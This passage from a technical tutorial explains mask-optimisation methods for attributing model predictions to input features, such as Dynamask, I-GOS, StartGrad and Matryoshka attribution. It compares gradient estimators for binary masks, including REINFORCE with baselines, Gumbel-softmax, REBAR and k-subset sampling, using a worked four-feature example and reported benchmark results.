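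This matters for the starting mask in Alzantot and colleagues' method, because they drew its weights at random between −20 and 20. Three quarters of those weights lie beyond ±5, where the mask entry is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so the run starts close to a random binary mask. Their optimiser, RMSProp, partly compensates by dividing each slope by a running average of its recent size. They compared their masks with other explanations only by eye, so their results don't show whether this start helps.

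### Two starts, two answers

To run this procedure on the four-feature model, its rule has to accept fractions. One formula that does so is

F = 0.1 + 0.8·[1 − (1 − mA·mB)(1 − mC)]

For binary masks it still gives 0.9 and 0.1. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of mask, the run maximises F − 0.2·(mA + mB + mC + mD), which is the negative of the preservation objective.

With every entry at 0.5, the output is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. Raising C increases the output by 0.6 per unit and the penalty by 0.2, so C has a net slope of 0.4. Raising A increases the output by only 0.2 per unit, because B is half hidden and C already supplies part of the evidence. This equals the increase in the penalty, so A has a net slope of zero, and so does B. D doesn't affect the output, so its net slope is −0.2. If each entry moves by half its net slope at every step, the run proceeds as follows.

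| Step | A and B | C | D | Output | Output minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

As C rises, A and B add less to the output, until their contribution is smaller than the penalty for including them. The run ends at {C}, the best possible mask.

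Now suppose the run starts with A and B at 0.9, C at 0.1 and D at 0.5. Raising C would increase the output by only 0.15 per unit, because A and B already supply most of the evidence. That is less than the penalty of 0.2, so C falls while A and B rise to 1. The run ends at {A,B}, with a net value of 0.5.

More steps do not help, because {A,B} is a local optimum, a mask that is better than every mask close to it but worse than one further away. Gradient descent gets stuck there, just as a search that changes one feature at a time does. On the straight line from {A,B} to {C}, the net value falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at the halfway point before it rises to 0.7.

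The net value at the start did not predict the outcome either. It was 0.28 for the start that led to {A,B} and 0.20 for the start that led to {C}.

### What rounding loses

Both runs ended with every entry at 0 or 1, so thresholding changed nothing. This is because the model's output is linear in each entry when the others are fixed. Real networks don't have this property, so the best value for an entry can be a fraction.

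Suppose the model responds fully to C once C reaches half strength, much as a classifier may recognise a robin that is half faded into a grey background. Raising C beyond 0.5 then increases the penalty without increasing the output. The best mask has C at 0.5 and everything else at 0, with an output of 0.9 and a net value of 0.8, which no binary mask matches. A cut-off of 0.4 rounds C up to 1 and gives a net value of 0.7, while a cut-off of 0.6 removes C and the output falls to 0.1. The continuous mask's score is for an input in which C is half visible, but after thresholding C is either fully visible or absent.

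Rounding can also fail when the evidence is spread across many features. If ten words each have a mask entry of 0.4 and together preserve the prediction, a cut-off of 0.5 removes all of them. An analyst who reports a set of features therefore needs to run the model again on the thresholded input and report that output.

Optimisers can also reduce the gap by pushing each mask entry towards 0 or 1 during the run. Crabbé and van der Schaar do this with the sorted area penalty from extremal perturbations. They start the penalty's weight at about 0.1 and typically multiply it by 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The prediction error dominates at first, and the entries of relevant features rise. The penalty dominates later, and the mask ends up almost binary.

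Another method, differentiable binary masking, divides each weight by a temperature before squashing it, and lowers the temperature during optimisation. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method as a comparison, lowering the temperature from 50 to 0.1. A weight of 1 then gives a mask entry of 0.505 at the start and 0.99995 at the end. A third option is to sample exact zeros and ones during optimisation, as hard concrete masks often do.

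Pushing entries to the ends of the range makes the mask almost binary, so it no longer ranks the features it keeps. Uendes and colleagues measured this effect on 100 ImageNet images using the insertion score minus the deletion score, both of which depend on the order of the features. For all three mask methods they tried, this difference peaked very early in the run and then declined, even as the masks improved on the objective. They conclude that such scores are unsuitable for masks meant to be binary. An analyst who wants a ranking may therefore do better with a mask from earlier in the run.

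### Dynamask on time series

Crabbé and van der Schaar developed Dynamask for time series. They start every mask entry at 0.5 to avoid favouring any feature, and repeat the optimisation at several mask sizes.

The simplest test of Dynamask used a formula in place of a network, so the relevant inputs were known. The data had 2,500 entries (50 features at 50 time steps), and the formula used about 5 per cent of them. The test measured precision (the share of selected inputs that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant inputs that are selected), each averaged over all selection cut-offs between 0 and 1. When only a few features mattered, Dynamask had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.58. The four alternatives had precisions of 0.99 or 1.00 but recalls of 0.14 to 0.16.

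Much of this apparent advantage comes from the mask's contrast. A precision of 1.00 averaged over all cut-offs means a method selected almost nothing irrelevant at any of them. Such a method already separated relevant from irrelevant inputs well, and its recall was low because most of its scores were small compared with its largest one. Dynamask pushes its entries towards 1, so they pass high cut-offs. This makes the result easier to read, but it makes the advantage weaker evidence that Dynamask found inputs the other methods missed.

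A harder test used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The data had three features at 200 time steps, and exactly one feature determined the label at each step. Dynamask's precision was 0.88, and the next best method's was 0.63. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path, had higher recall than Dynamask (0.78 against 0.70) because it marked 87 per cent of all inputs as relevant. Dynamask marked 32 per cent, and the true share was a third. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked, Dynamask's lead was smaller, at 0.85 against 0.79.

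Dynamask had some help because Crabbé and van der Schaar searched mask sizes close to the true share. They tried 15 to 35 per cent in this test and at most 5 per cent in the simpler one. They justify the 5 per cent limit by observing that the error stopped falling near it, which an analyst could also see without knowing the answer. Finding one mask took about 50 seconds in the harder test.

Nobody knows which inputs in hospital records are relevant, so Crabbé and van der Schaar tested each method by replacing the inputs it ranked highest and measuring how much a network's predictions changed. The network predicts whether a patient will die from 31 features recorded over 48 hours, and each replaced input was set to its feature's average over time. Replacing the inputs Dynamask ranked highest shifted the predictions most, but few predictions changed from survival to death or the reverse.

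### Averaging the gradient over a longer path

The local gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change in the mask, so the search stayed at {A,B}, where a small amount of C makes no difference. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) introduces I-GOS, a method for the deletion game that replaces the local gradient with gradients averaged along a path. I-GOS relies on the analyst already knowing roughly where the class score is lowest, which is at the fully hidden input. That input is a bad answer only because of the penalty on hidden pixels.

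At each step, I-GOS computes the gradient of the class score at about 20 points on a straight line from the current mask to the empty mask, then averages these gradients. It uses the ordinary gradients of the size and smoothness penalties. Qi and colleagues speculate that the averaged direction leads past local optima because it points more directly to the lowest class score.

The same averaging lets the preservation search leave {A,B}, where it was stuck. As A and B are scaled by t, which runs from 1 down to 0, the slope for C is 0.8·(1 − t²). This is zero at {A,B} but averages 0.53, which exceeds the penalty of 0.2, so C rises to 1. The slope for A and B is then 0.8·t·(1 − t), which averages 0.13 and is now below the penalty. A and B therefore fall to 0, and the search ends at {C}.

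The net value drops from 0.5 to 0.3 on the way, so a procedure that accepts only improvements would never make this move. I-GOS can make it because of how it chooses its step size. It tries a large step first and shrinks it until the objective falls by enough. If the step shrinks to a fixed minimum, I-GOS takes it anyway.

Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with Fong and Vedaldi's original optimiser on 5,000 ImageNet images. At a mask resolution of 28 × 28, I-GOS reached a lower total loss at each of three penalty settings (0.224 against 0.335, 0.374 against 0.486, and 0.610 against 0.679), so the original optimiser must often have stopped short of the best available mask. I-GOS was also faster, taking 6 seconds per full-resolution image against 17, because it needed about 13 steps while the original ran for up to 500.

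The deletion score (lower is better) and the insertion score (higher is better) also improved. Tests on the image network VGG19 that removed parts of the method show where the improvement came from.

| Method | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's optimiser | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
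| I-GOS with a fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |
| I-GOS without added noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

The last row refers to the random noise that I-GOS adds to the image at each point on the path to keep the mask from becoming an adversarial pattern. At full resolution, I-GOS without noise did no better than the original on insertion and worse on deletion, so the averaged gradient alone does not explain the gain there. On the coarse grid, where adversarial patterns are harder to form, most of the gain remained without noise.

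Qi and colleagues have no proof that I-GOS converges, and they report that some runs still stopped at local optima. I-GOS also tended to fail when the network's confidence was below 0.01 or its prediction was wrong.

### Choosing a better start

The starting mask may determine which optimum a run reaches, but Uendes and colleagues found that earlier researchers had paid little attention to how they chose it. Image methods often began with every entry at 1, and time-series methods with every entry at 0.5.

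StartGrad uses gradients to choose the initial mask for the ordinary optimisation. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's output once, on the unmasked input, and takes absolute values. A few of these values are usually very large and most are tiny, so using them directly would set nearly every mask entry close to 0. StartGrad therefore applies a quantile transformation, which keeps the order of the values and spreads them evenly between 0 and 1. For example, gradients of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 3 become mask entries of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

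Uendes and colleagues state two propositions about the rate-distortion objective at the start of the run, meaning the expected distortion plus λ times the size of the mask:

- If the model is locally linear around the input, StartGrad's objective is at most that of a mask with uniformly random entries.
- StartGrad's objective is at most that of the all-ones mask if λ ≥ 2K/d, where d is the number of features and K is the largest distortion possible.

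The argument for the comparison with random entries is that both masks have an average entry of 0.5, and so have the same size penalty, but StartGrad protects the features the model is most sensitive to. The proof's claim that StartGrad has lower distortion "by design" needs a further assumption, because the effect of hiding a feature also depends on how far its reference value is from its original value.

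Suppose a linear model has two features. The first has a gradient of 2 and lies 1 unit from its reference value, while the second has a gradient of 1 and lies 10 units away. Hiding the first changes the output by 2, and hiding the second changes it by 10. StartGrad keeps the feature with the larger gradient and hides the other, so the output changes by 10. A mask with random entries hides half of each feature on average, which changes the output by 6. The proposition fails in this case even though the model is linear. It becomes much more plausible if the distances to the reference values are unrelated to the gradients.

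The linearity assumption is also doubtful. It requires the masked input to stay close to the original, but a mask whose entries average 0.5 mixes the image half and half with noise. Uendes and colleagues do not test this directly. The assumption fails completely in the four-feature model. When nothing is hidden, C makes A and B redundant and they make C redundant, so every gradient is zero. A linear approximation predicts that hiding all four features changes nothing, but the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1. StartGrad would therefore have no basis for ranking the features.

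The comparison with the all-ones mask does not depend on linearity, and its proof does not use the gradient. The all-ones mask has no distortion and a size penalty of λd. Any mask with an average entry of 0.5 has half that penalty and a distortion of at most K, so with enough features the smaller penalty outweighs any distortion. For a 256 × 256 image and K = 2, this happens once λ reaches about 0.00006. Random entries satisfy the same inequality, as Uendes and colleagues remark, and so would a mask that ranked the features in reverse.

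The case for StartGrad depends on its experiments. Even a correct proof would apply only to the start of the optimisation, and in the four-feature example, the initial mask with the better objective value led to the worse final mask.

Uendes and colleagues tested masks on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, scoring each mask by dividing the share of the class probability retained by the share of the image information retained. With Fong and Vedaldi's pixel masks, starting from StartGrad scored a median of 2.1 points higher than starting from all ones after 50 steps. After 300 steps, scores were around 66 and the difference was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Results were similar for masks over wavelets, which describe an image as a sum of small patterns of different sizes.

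The result was very different for ShearletX, which masks the coefficients of shearlets. These patterns also have a direction, so they capture edges well. With ShearletX, StartGrad's median lead grew from 53 points after 50 steps to 236 after 300, on scores of around 480. StartGrad needed about 45 steps to match the score that the all-ones start reached in 300.

Scores this high need careful interpretation because the score can be higher for a mask that no longer preserves the prediction. For example, a mask that retains 10 per cent of the class probability and 0.1 per cent of the information scores 100, while one that retains all the probability and 2 per cent of the information scores only 50. Here, though, StartGrad's masks retained more of both the class probability and the image than masks from a random start.

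Two further tests on wavelet masks show how much the starting mask matters. When Uendes and colleagues shuffled the gradients before building the starting mask, StartGrad did about as well as a random start, so its advantage comes from the gradients. They also reversed the ranking, giving the lowest entries to the features with the largest gradients, and the optimiser did not recover from this poor start during the run.

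On time series, StartGrad mostly sped up the optimisation. One test used a method that learns its reference values and a synthetic dataset where the relevant feature switches over time. After 50 steps, recall was 0.81 with StartGrad, 0.75 when all mask values started at 0.5, and 0.70 when they all started at 1. After 500 steps, all three starting masks led to a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.99.

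In the deletion game on the same data, however, the all-ones start never caught up. Its precision after 500 steps was 0.76, against 0.93 for the start at 0.5 and 0.95 for StartGrad. This may be because, as in the four-feature model, a deletion search that starts with nothing hidden can fail to make any progress when the evidence is redundant. The all-ones start did recover on another synthetic dataset, so the problem depends on the data.

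### Learning all sizes at once

I-GOS and StartGrad still need a penalty weight. Arora and colleagues remove it by fixing the mask to a randomly chosen size at each step. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, mainly masks components inside a language model instead of its input. These components include attention heads, which move information between words, and the blocks that process each word separately. A component's reference value is the value it takes on a paired prompt with a different answer. The method learns one score per component from many such pairs, so it explains how the model performs a task instead of explaining a single prediction.

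Each step draws a size k at random between 1 and one less than the number of components. The mask entry for component i is then

mᵢ = sigmoid(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is the component's score and c is a shift, the same for all components, chosen so that the entries add up to k. This is a soft top-k mask, because the k components with the highest scores tend to have entries near 1 and the rest entries near 0. The method blends each component with its reference value accordingly, runs the model, and backpropagates to the scores.

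All sizes share the same scores, so the components kept at a small size are also kept at every larger one. The method is named after Russian dolls because its masks nest in this way. The scores rank the components, and an analyst can cut the ranking at any size.

The total size is fixed, so raising one entry lowers others, and this replaces the penalty. In the four-feature model, if all scores start at zero and k is 2, every entry is 0.5. The output slopes are 0.2 for A and B, 0.6 for C and 0 for D, with an average of 0.25. The gradient for each score is proportional to its slope minus this average, which is −0.05 for A and B, 0.35 for C and −0.25 for D. The penalised run at the start of this section instead subtracted a fixed 0.2 from the same slopes.

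This also explains why the first step recovers input-times-gradient. The slope for a mask entry is the component's gradient multiplied by the difference between its original and reference values, and keeping the mask's size fixed only subtracts the average slope. Arora and colleagues compute the gradient on the partly masked model, whereas the standard method uses the unmasked one. The strength of the starting mask depends on k, so averaging the first step over k averages input-times-gradient along a path from everything hidden to nothing hidden. This gives a form of integrated gradients that puts most weight on the middle of the path. Later steps leave this path because the mask entries are no longer all equal.

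On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of language model and task, Matryoshka attribution leads the official ranking with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages, over mask sizes, how strongly the masked model favours the right answer over the alternative, relative to the full model, so a mask that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the masked models favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because the masks left out components that push the output towards the alternative.

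Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and add a measure that records only whether the masked model still favours the right answer, with more weight on small masks. On that measure, their method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. Drawing small mask sizes more often puts their method ahead but lowers its benchmark score, so the analyst now has to choose the distribution of k instead of the penalty weight.

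Matryoshka attribution needs less compute than older mask-learning methods. With attention heads and whole blocks as components, it takes 500 training steps, while a single run of either of two older methods takes 3,000 and produces a mask of only one size. Repeating those methods to cover all sizes takes about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution, which still scored 0.21 higher on average than either.

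Nested masks can't always be the best at every size. In the altered four-feature model of the previous section, the best single feature is C but the best pair is {A,B}, so no single ranking gives both. This seems to matter little for the tasks in the benchmark. When Arora and colleagues trained the two older methods separately at different sizes, on average 97 per cent of the components in a smaller mask also appeared in the larger ones for one method, and 90 per cent for the other.

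The method also faces the thresholding gap, because it trains on soft masks but the benchmark scores hard ones. To test whether this hurts, Arora and colleagues trained with hard masks in the forward pass and the soft mask's gradients in the backward pass. The average score fell from 2.06 to 1.96 for attention heads and blocks, but rose from 6.59 to 6.88 for the connections between them. Training on soft masks therefore did little harm here, perhaps because the random sizes already gave every component a wide range of mask values.

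## Random binary masks and the variance of their gradients

Gradient descent on a continuous mask optimises the model's output for half-visible features, and the analyst then has to round the result. The alternative is to give each feature a keep-probability pᵢ and draw binary masks at random. The objective is the average over these draws,

J(p) = E[f(m)] − λ·Σpᵢ

where f(m) is the model's output on the masked input, and each entry of m is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of kept features is exactly Σpᵢ, so only the model's output requires sampling.

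The score is an average over binary masks, so no set of keep-probabilities can score higher than the best binary mask. Fractional values therefore have no advantage. When the model responded fully to C at half strength, a continuous mask gained by setting C to 0.5, but a keep-probability of 0.5 gains nothing because C is fully visible in half of the draws and absent from the rest.

Sampling binary masks does not remove local optima. In the four-feature model, the expected output is the previous section's formula F for continuous masks, with probabilities in place of mask entries. Exact gradient ascent would therefore take the same steps and could still end at {A,B}. For a real network, the exact gradient is infeasible to compute because it is a sum over 2^d masks. The methods below differ in how they estimate it.

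### The score-function estimator

The expected output is the sum of P(m)·f(m) over all masks, where P(m) is the probability of drawing m. Only P(m) depends on the keep-probabilities, so the gradient is the sum of f(m)·∇P(m). Since ∇P(m) = P(m)·∇log P(m), this sum is again an average over draws:

∇E[f(m)] = E[f(m)·∇log P(m)]

An analyst can therefore draw some masks, run the model on each, multiply each output by the gradient of that mask's log-probability, and average the products. This is the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE. It is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) points out that the estimator doesn't require differentiating the model. So it also works for models that return only outputs.

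For feature i, the gradient of the log-probability is Sᵢ = 1/pᵢ if the mask keeps the feature and −1/(1 − pᵢ) if the mask hides it. When every keep-probability in the four-feature model is 0.5, Sᵢ is 2 or −2. Drawing {C,D}, with output 0.9, gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for C and D and −1.8 for A and B. Drawing {A}, with output 0.1, gives 0.2 for A and −0.2 for the others. Every draw raises the probability of the features it kept, and raises it more when the output is higher, so the estimates are right only on average.

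The true gradient for C is the average output with C kept, 0.9, minus the average with C hidden, 0.3, which is 0.6. The output is 0.9 in five of eight draws and 0.1 in the other three, so the average of f² is 0.51. The variance of a single-draw estimate is

4 × 0.51 − 0.6² = 1.68

The standard deviation is about 1.3, more than twice the gradient itself.

### Subtracting a baseline

A control variate reduces this noise. The simplest one is a constant baseline c, which turns the estimate into (f(m) − c)·Sᵢ. The average of Sᵢ is zero, so subtracting c·Sᵢ leaves the average estimate unchanged. With c set to the mean output, 0.6, the variance for C falls to

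4 × (0.51 − 0.36) − 0.6² = 0.24

Drawing {A} now gives −1 for A and 1 for the others, so a bad mask lowers the probability of what it kept.

| Feature | True gradient | Variance without baseline | Variance with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| D | 0 | 2.04 | 0.60 |

Averaging N draws divides the variance by N. Reducing the standard error for C to 0.06, a tenth of its gradient, takes 467 draws without the baseline and 67 with it. The same relative precision for A takes 5,000 draws without the baseline and 1,400 with it, because A's gradient is smaller and its estimate is noisier. Running all 16 masks would give the exact gradients, so sampling makes sense only for inputs with far more features.

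The mean output is not always a good baseline. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general rule for control variates. If R is an unbiased estimate and Z has mean zero, then R − ηZ has the lowest variance when η = Cov(R,Z)/Var(Z), and has lower variance than R only when η lies between zero and twice that value. For a single feature, Z is Sᵢ and the best baseline is E[f·Sᵢ²]/E[Sᵢ²]. *Collective is different* (2025), a study of self-organised patterns, derives the corresponding formula for a whole gradient vector.

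When every keep-probability is 0.5, Sᵢ² is always 4, so the best baseline is the mean output. If the optimiser raises C's keep-probability to 0.9 while the others remain at 0.5, S for C is 1.11 when C is kept and −10 when it is hidden, and the rare draws that hide C cause most of the noise. The best baseline is then 0.36, close to the average output without C. Subtracting the mean output, 0.84, raises the variance from 2.64 to 3.76, whereas subtracting 0.36 lowers it to 1.20.

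A baseline can also depend on the input, as long as it does not depend on the sampled mask. INVASE trains a selector on random binary masks and subtracts the log-probability that a second network, given the whole input, assigns to the label (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021, *Have We Learned to Explain?*). If a review is hard to classify even in full, the selector is then not penalised for the words the mask kept.

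The estimator's main weakness, which baselines do not remove, is that it multiplies the same output by every feature's Sᵢ, so each feature's estimate includes the noise from all the others. At keep-probabilities of 0.5 with the mean subtracted, the variances of the d estimates add up to at least d − 1 times the squared length of the gradient. For a 28 × 28 mask, it therefore takes at least 783 draws to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. An optimiser can still progress with fewer draws per step, because many small steps average out some of the noise, but it needs many runs of the model.

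### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

When the model's gradients are available, the backward pass can compute a separate slope for each feature. But a random binary mask value has no useful slope, since a tiny change in its probability pᵢ almost never changes the value drawn. Jang and colleagues, and independently Maddison and colleagues, addressed this by drawing noise from a distribution that doesn't depend on pᵢ, then replacing the binary value with a continuous one between 0 and 1.

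They started from a known way of drawing one of several categories with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each category, convert it into Gumbel noise g = −log(−log u), and pick the category with the largest value of log πᵢ + gᵢ. This picks category i with probability exactly πᵢ. Replacing the hard choice of the largest value with a softmax gives

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

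where τ is the temperature. At low temperatures one entry of y is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. At high temperatures the entries are nearly equal. The result is a sample from the Gumbel-softmax or Concrete distribution.

A mask entry has two categories, keep and hide, and only the difference between their noise terms matters. The formula becomes

m = sigmoid([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/τ)

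with a single random number u. The first logarithm is the log-odds of keeping the feature, and this is the quantity that the optimiser adjusts. The random number does not depend on p, so once it is fixed, m changes smoothly with the log-odds and backpropagation works as usual.

The slope of m with respect to the log-odds is m(1 − m)/τ. At p = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the slope is 2.5 for u = 0.5, 0.17 for u = 0.6, and almost zero for u = 0.9. The gradient estimate is noisy because it depends on the few draws of u near 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the same three draws give slopes of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.09. These slopes vary much less, but their average over all u is 0.167, while the true slope of the keep-probability is 0.25.

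The table compares the estimators on a model that outputs the number of features kept out of 100, with every keep-probability set to 0.5. Each estimator approximates the gradient of the expected output with respect to one feature's log-odds of being kept. The true gradient is 0.25.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Variance of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Score function, mean subtracted | 0.25 | 6.19 |
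| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

The relaxation has lower variance because, in this example, each feature's slope depends only on that feature's own noise. With one feature instead of 100, the score-function estimator with the mean subtracted would have no variance.

Jang and colleagues recommend starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. They tested the method on a generative model of handwritten digits with 200 binary variables. They evaluated all of the models with discrete samples, and their method still had a lower test loss (105.0) than the score-function estimator (112.2) and MuProp (109.7), a version of that estimator with a more elaborate baseline. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Covert, Qiu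 and colleagues, 2023) also uses the relaxation, because the variance of REINFORCE makes it ineffective in many problems.

The bias does more harm when the model's response is curved. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) minimised the average of (b − 0.45)² over a random bit b. The loss is 0.2025 for b = 0 and 0.3025 for b = 1, so the best solution is always to choose 0. The relaxed bit can take values near 0.45, where the loss is almost zero, and the optimiser settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1. Continuous masks have the same thresholding gap. Lowering the temperature fixed it in this simple problem.

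### Binary inputs with borrowed slopes

The relaxation also loses a main benefit of sampling, since the model again receives partly visible features. Jang and colleagues' straight-through version avoids this by rounding the mask before running the model and using the gradient of the unrounded mask in the backward pass.

The model then receives true binary masks, but backpropagation computes its slope only where features are fully visible or fully hidden. For example, a classifier might start to recognise C at 40 per cent visibility and recognise it fully at 60 per cent. Its output is flat near 0 and near 1, so the straight-through gradient is zero for every draw, even though keeping C matters a great deal. Neither more samples nor a lower temperature helps. Working on image generation, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, also conclude that the bias of the straight-through version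 persists as the temperature approaches zero, unless the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They add that the Gumbel noise makes its gradients highly variable.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced the hard concrete distribution, a compromise between binary and continuous masks, to remove weights from networks. It stretches a relaxed sample between 0 and 1 to a slightly wider range, such as −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. At p = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.5, about 23 per cent of the draws are exactly 0, about 23 per cent are exactly 1, and the rest lie in between.

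The probability that an entry is above zero has a closed form, so the size penalty needs no sampling. With stretching limits γ < 0 and ζ > 1, it is

P(m > 0) = sigmoid(log-odds − τ·log(−γ/ζ))

This penalty is the same for an entry of 0.3 as for a fully kept feature, whereas an L1 penalty would add only 0.3. A feature therefore avoids the penalty in a given draw only if it is completely hidden. However, a clipped entry has zero gradient, so each draw provides gradient information about the model's output only for entries between 0 and 1.

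### REBAR

Tucker and colleagues' own method uses the relaxation as a control variate for the score-function estimator. A relaxed mask and the binary mask it rounds to usually produce similar outputs, so the noise in their gradient estimates is strongly correlated. Subtracting the relaxed estimate therefore removes much of the noise. The method then adds back a low-variance estimate of the subtracted term's mean, obtained by backpropagating through the relaxed mask.

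Each step begins with a binary mask m and the relaxed mask m′ made from the same random numbers. REBAR then draws a second relaxed mask, m̃, from among those that round to m. The gradient estimate is

[f(m) − η·f(m̃)]·∇log P(m) + η·∇f(m′) − η·∇f(m̃)

The terms with η cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased at every temperature. The optimiser can therefore tune both η and the temperature during the run purely to reduce variance. The model still receives relaxed masks, but odd behaviour on them can only add noise, whereas with Gumbel-softmax such behaviour can also bias the estimate.

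REBAR found the correct solution to the problem with the random bit. In training generative models, it had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators tested. It requires about twice as much computation per step as Gumbel-softmax or a score-function estimator with a learned baseline. Tucker and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give the score-function estimator two samples per step, which would halve its variance.

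### Drawing exactly k features

Sampling each mask entry independently produces masks of varying size, so the analyst still has to choose a weight for the size penalty. Sampling exactly k features removes the need for that weight, as fixing the area does in extremal perturbations, but the entries are then no longer independent.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, which trains a selector to assign a weight to every feature. L2X makes k independent Gumbel-softmax draws from those weights at a temperature of 0.1, then forms the mask by taking each feature's largest value across the draws. Two draws can pick the same feature, so the mask may keep fewer than k features.

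Duplicate draws can change which explanation L2X favours. In the altered four-feature model, C alone gives 0.7 and A and B together give 0.9, so {A,B} is the best pair. If L2X gives A and B half the weight each, two draws select both features only half the time and otherwise select one of them twice, so the average output is 0.5. Putting all the weight on C gives 0.7, so training favours C even though the analyst allowed two features. After training, L2X explains an input by keeping the k features with the largest weights, which is not the procedure it optimised.

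Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, draw features without replacement. They add Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each weight and select the features with the k largest results, which is equivalent to drawing features one by one and removing each from the pool. If A and B share all the weight, two draws now always select both.

To make this differentiable, Xie and Ermon apply a softmax k times. After each pass they lower the scores of the features it largely selected, and the final mask is the sum of the k results. At a temperature of 1 or above, a feature with a higher noisy score never gets a lower mask entry. At lower temperatures it can. In their example, two features should both have entries of 1, but the one with the higher score gets 0.95 and the other gets 1.05. An entry of 1.05 also pushes the feature slightly past its original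 value.

They illustrate the difference with a six-word review, "read the book forget the movie", and a limit of ten words. L2X selected only part of the review, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Their method kept all six words. Across a large set of film reviews, its advantage was small. With their method, the model's prediction from the selected words matched its original prediction in 91.7 per cent of cases, compared with 90.7 per cent for L2X. For selected sentences, the figures were 83.2 and 82.9 per cent.

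### The score-function estimator for k features

Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024), in *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, ask whether researchers gave up on unbiased estimates too early. Their distribution consists of independent coin flips, restricted to outcomes with exactly k features kept. The probability of a mask is then the product of its coin-flip probabilities divided by the probability that exactly k features come up:

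∇log P(m) = Σ ∇log P(mᵢ) − ∇log P(exactly k kept)

Computing the last term directly would mean summing over every subset of size k, and there are about 10^54 ways to choose 30 of 784 pixels. Wijk and colleagues compute it efficiently with a Fourier transform. One could also process the features one at a time, tracking the probability of having kept 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k. If j of the first i features are kept, then either j of the first i − 1 are kept and feature i is hidden, or j − 1 of them are kept and feature i is kept too. For 30 of 784 pixels this takes about 23,500 small steps, none of which requires running the model.

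To reduce variance, Wijk and colleagues draw several masks and subtract a baseline from each mask's output, namely the average output of the other masks. If five masks give outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the baseline for the first is 0.5. Leaving out the mask's own output keeps the estimate unbiased. Subtracting the average of all five would shrink every estimate to 80 per cent of its proper size.

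They tested this by choosing 30 pixels from which a second network had to classify or reconstruct images. All methods used five samples per step.

| Method | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, KMNIST | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed subset sampling | 0.898 | 0.777 | 0.604 | 28.7 min |
| Straight-through version | 0.898 | 0.774 | 0.591 | 29.1 min |
| Score function, no control variate | 0.627 | 0.643 | 0.425 | 17.0 min |
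| Score function, with control variate | 0.921 | 0.809 | 0.634 | 17.4 min |

Adding the control variate made the worst method the best and took less than half a minute longer. The improved method had the best average in eight of nine comparisons, including the reconstruction tests, although the relaxed methods improved faster early in training. The relaxed methods took longer to run because they apply the softmax 30 times in sequence.

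These experiments selected one set of pixels for an entire dataset and trained the second network to use it. Explaining one prediction of a fixed model is different because nothing can be shared across images and the model has not adapted to missing pixels. Still, the results show that high variance alone is not enough to rule out score-function estimators.

### Implicit maximum likelihood and SIMPLE

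Two further methods run the model on exactly k features and use its gradient to choose which features to swap. *Implicit MLE* (I-MLE; Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi, 2021) adds noise to the feature scores and keeps the top k. It then uses the model's gradient to shift every score in the direction that should improve the objective, adds the same noise, and takes the top k again. The difference between the two masks is the gradient estimate.

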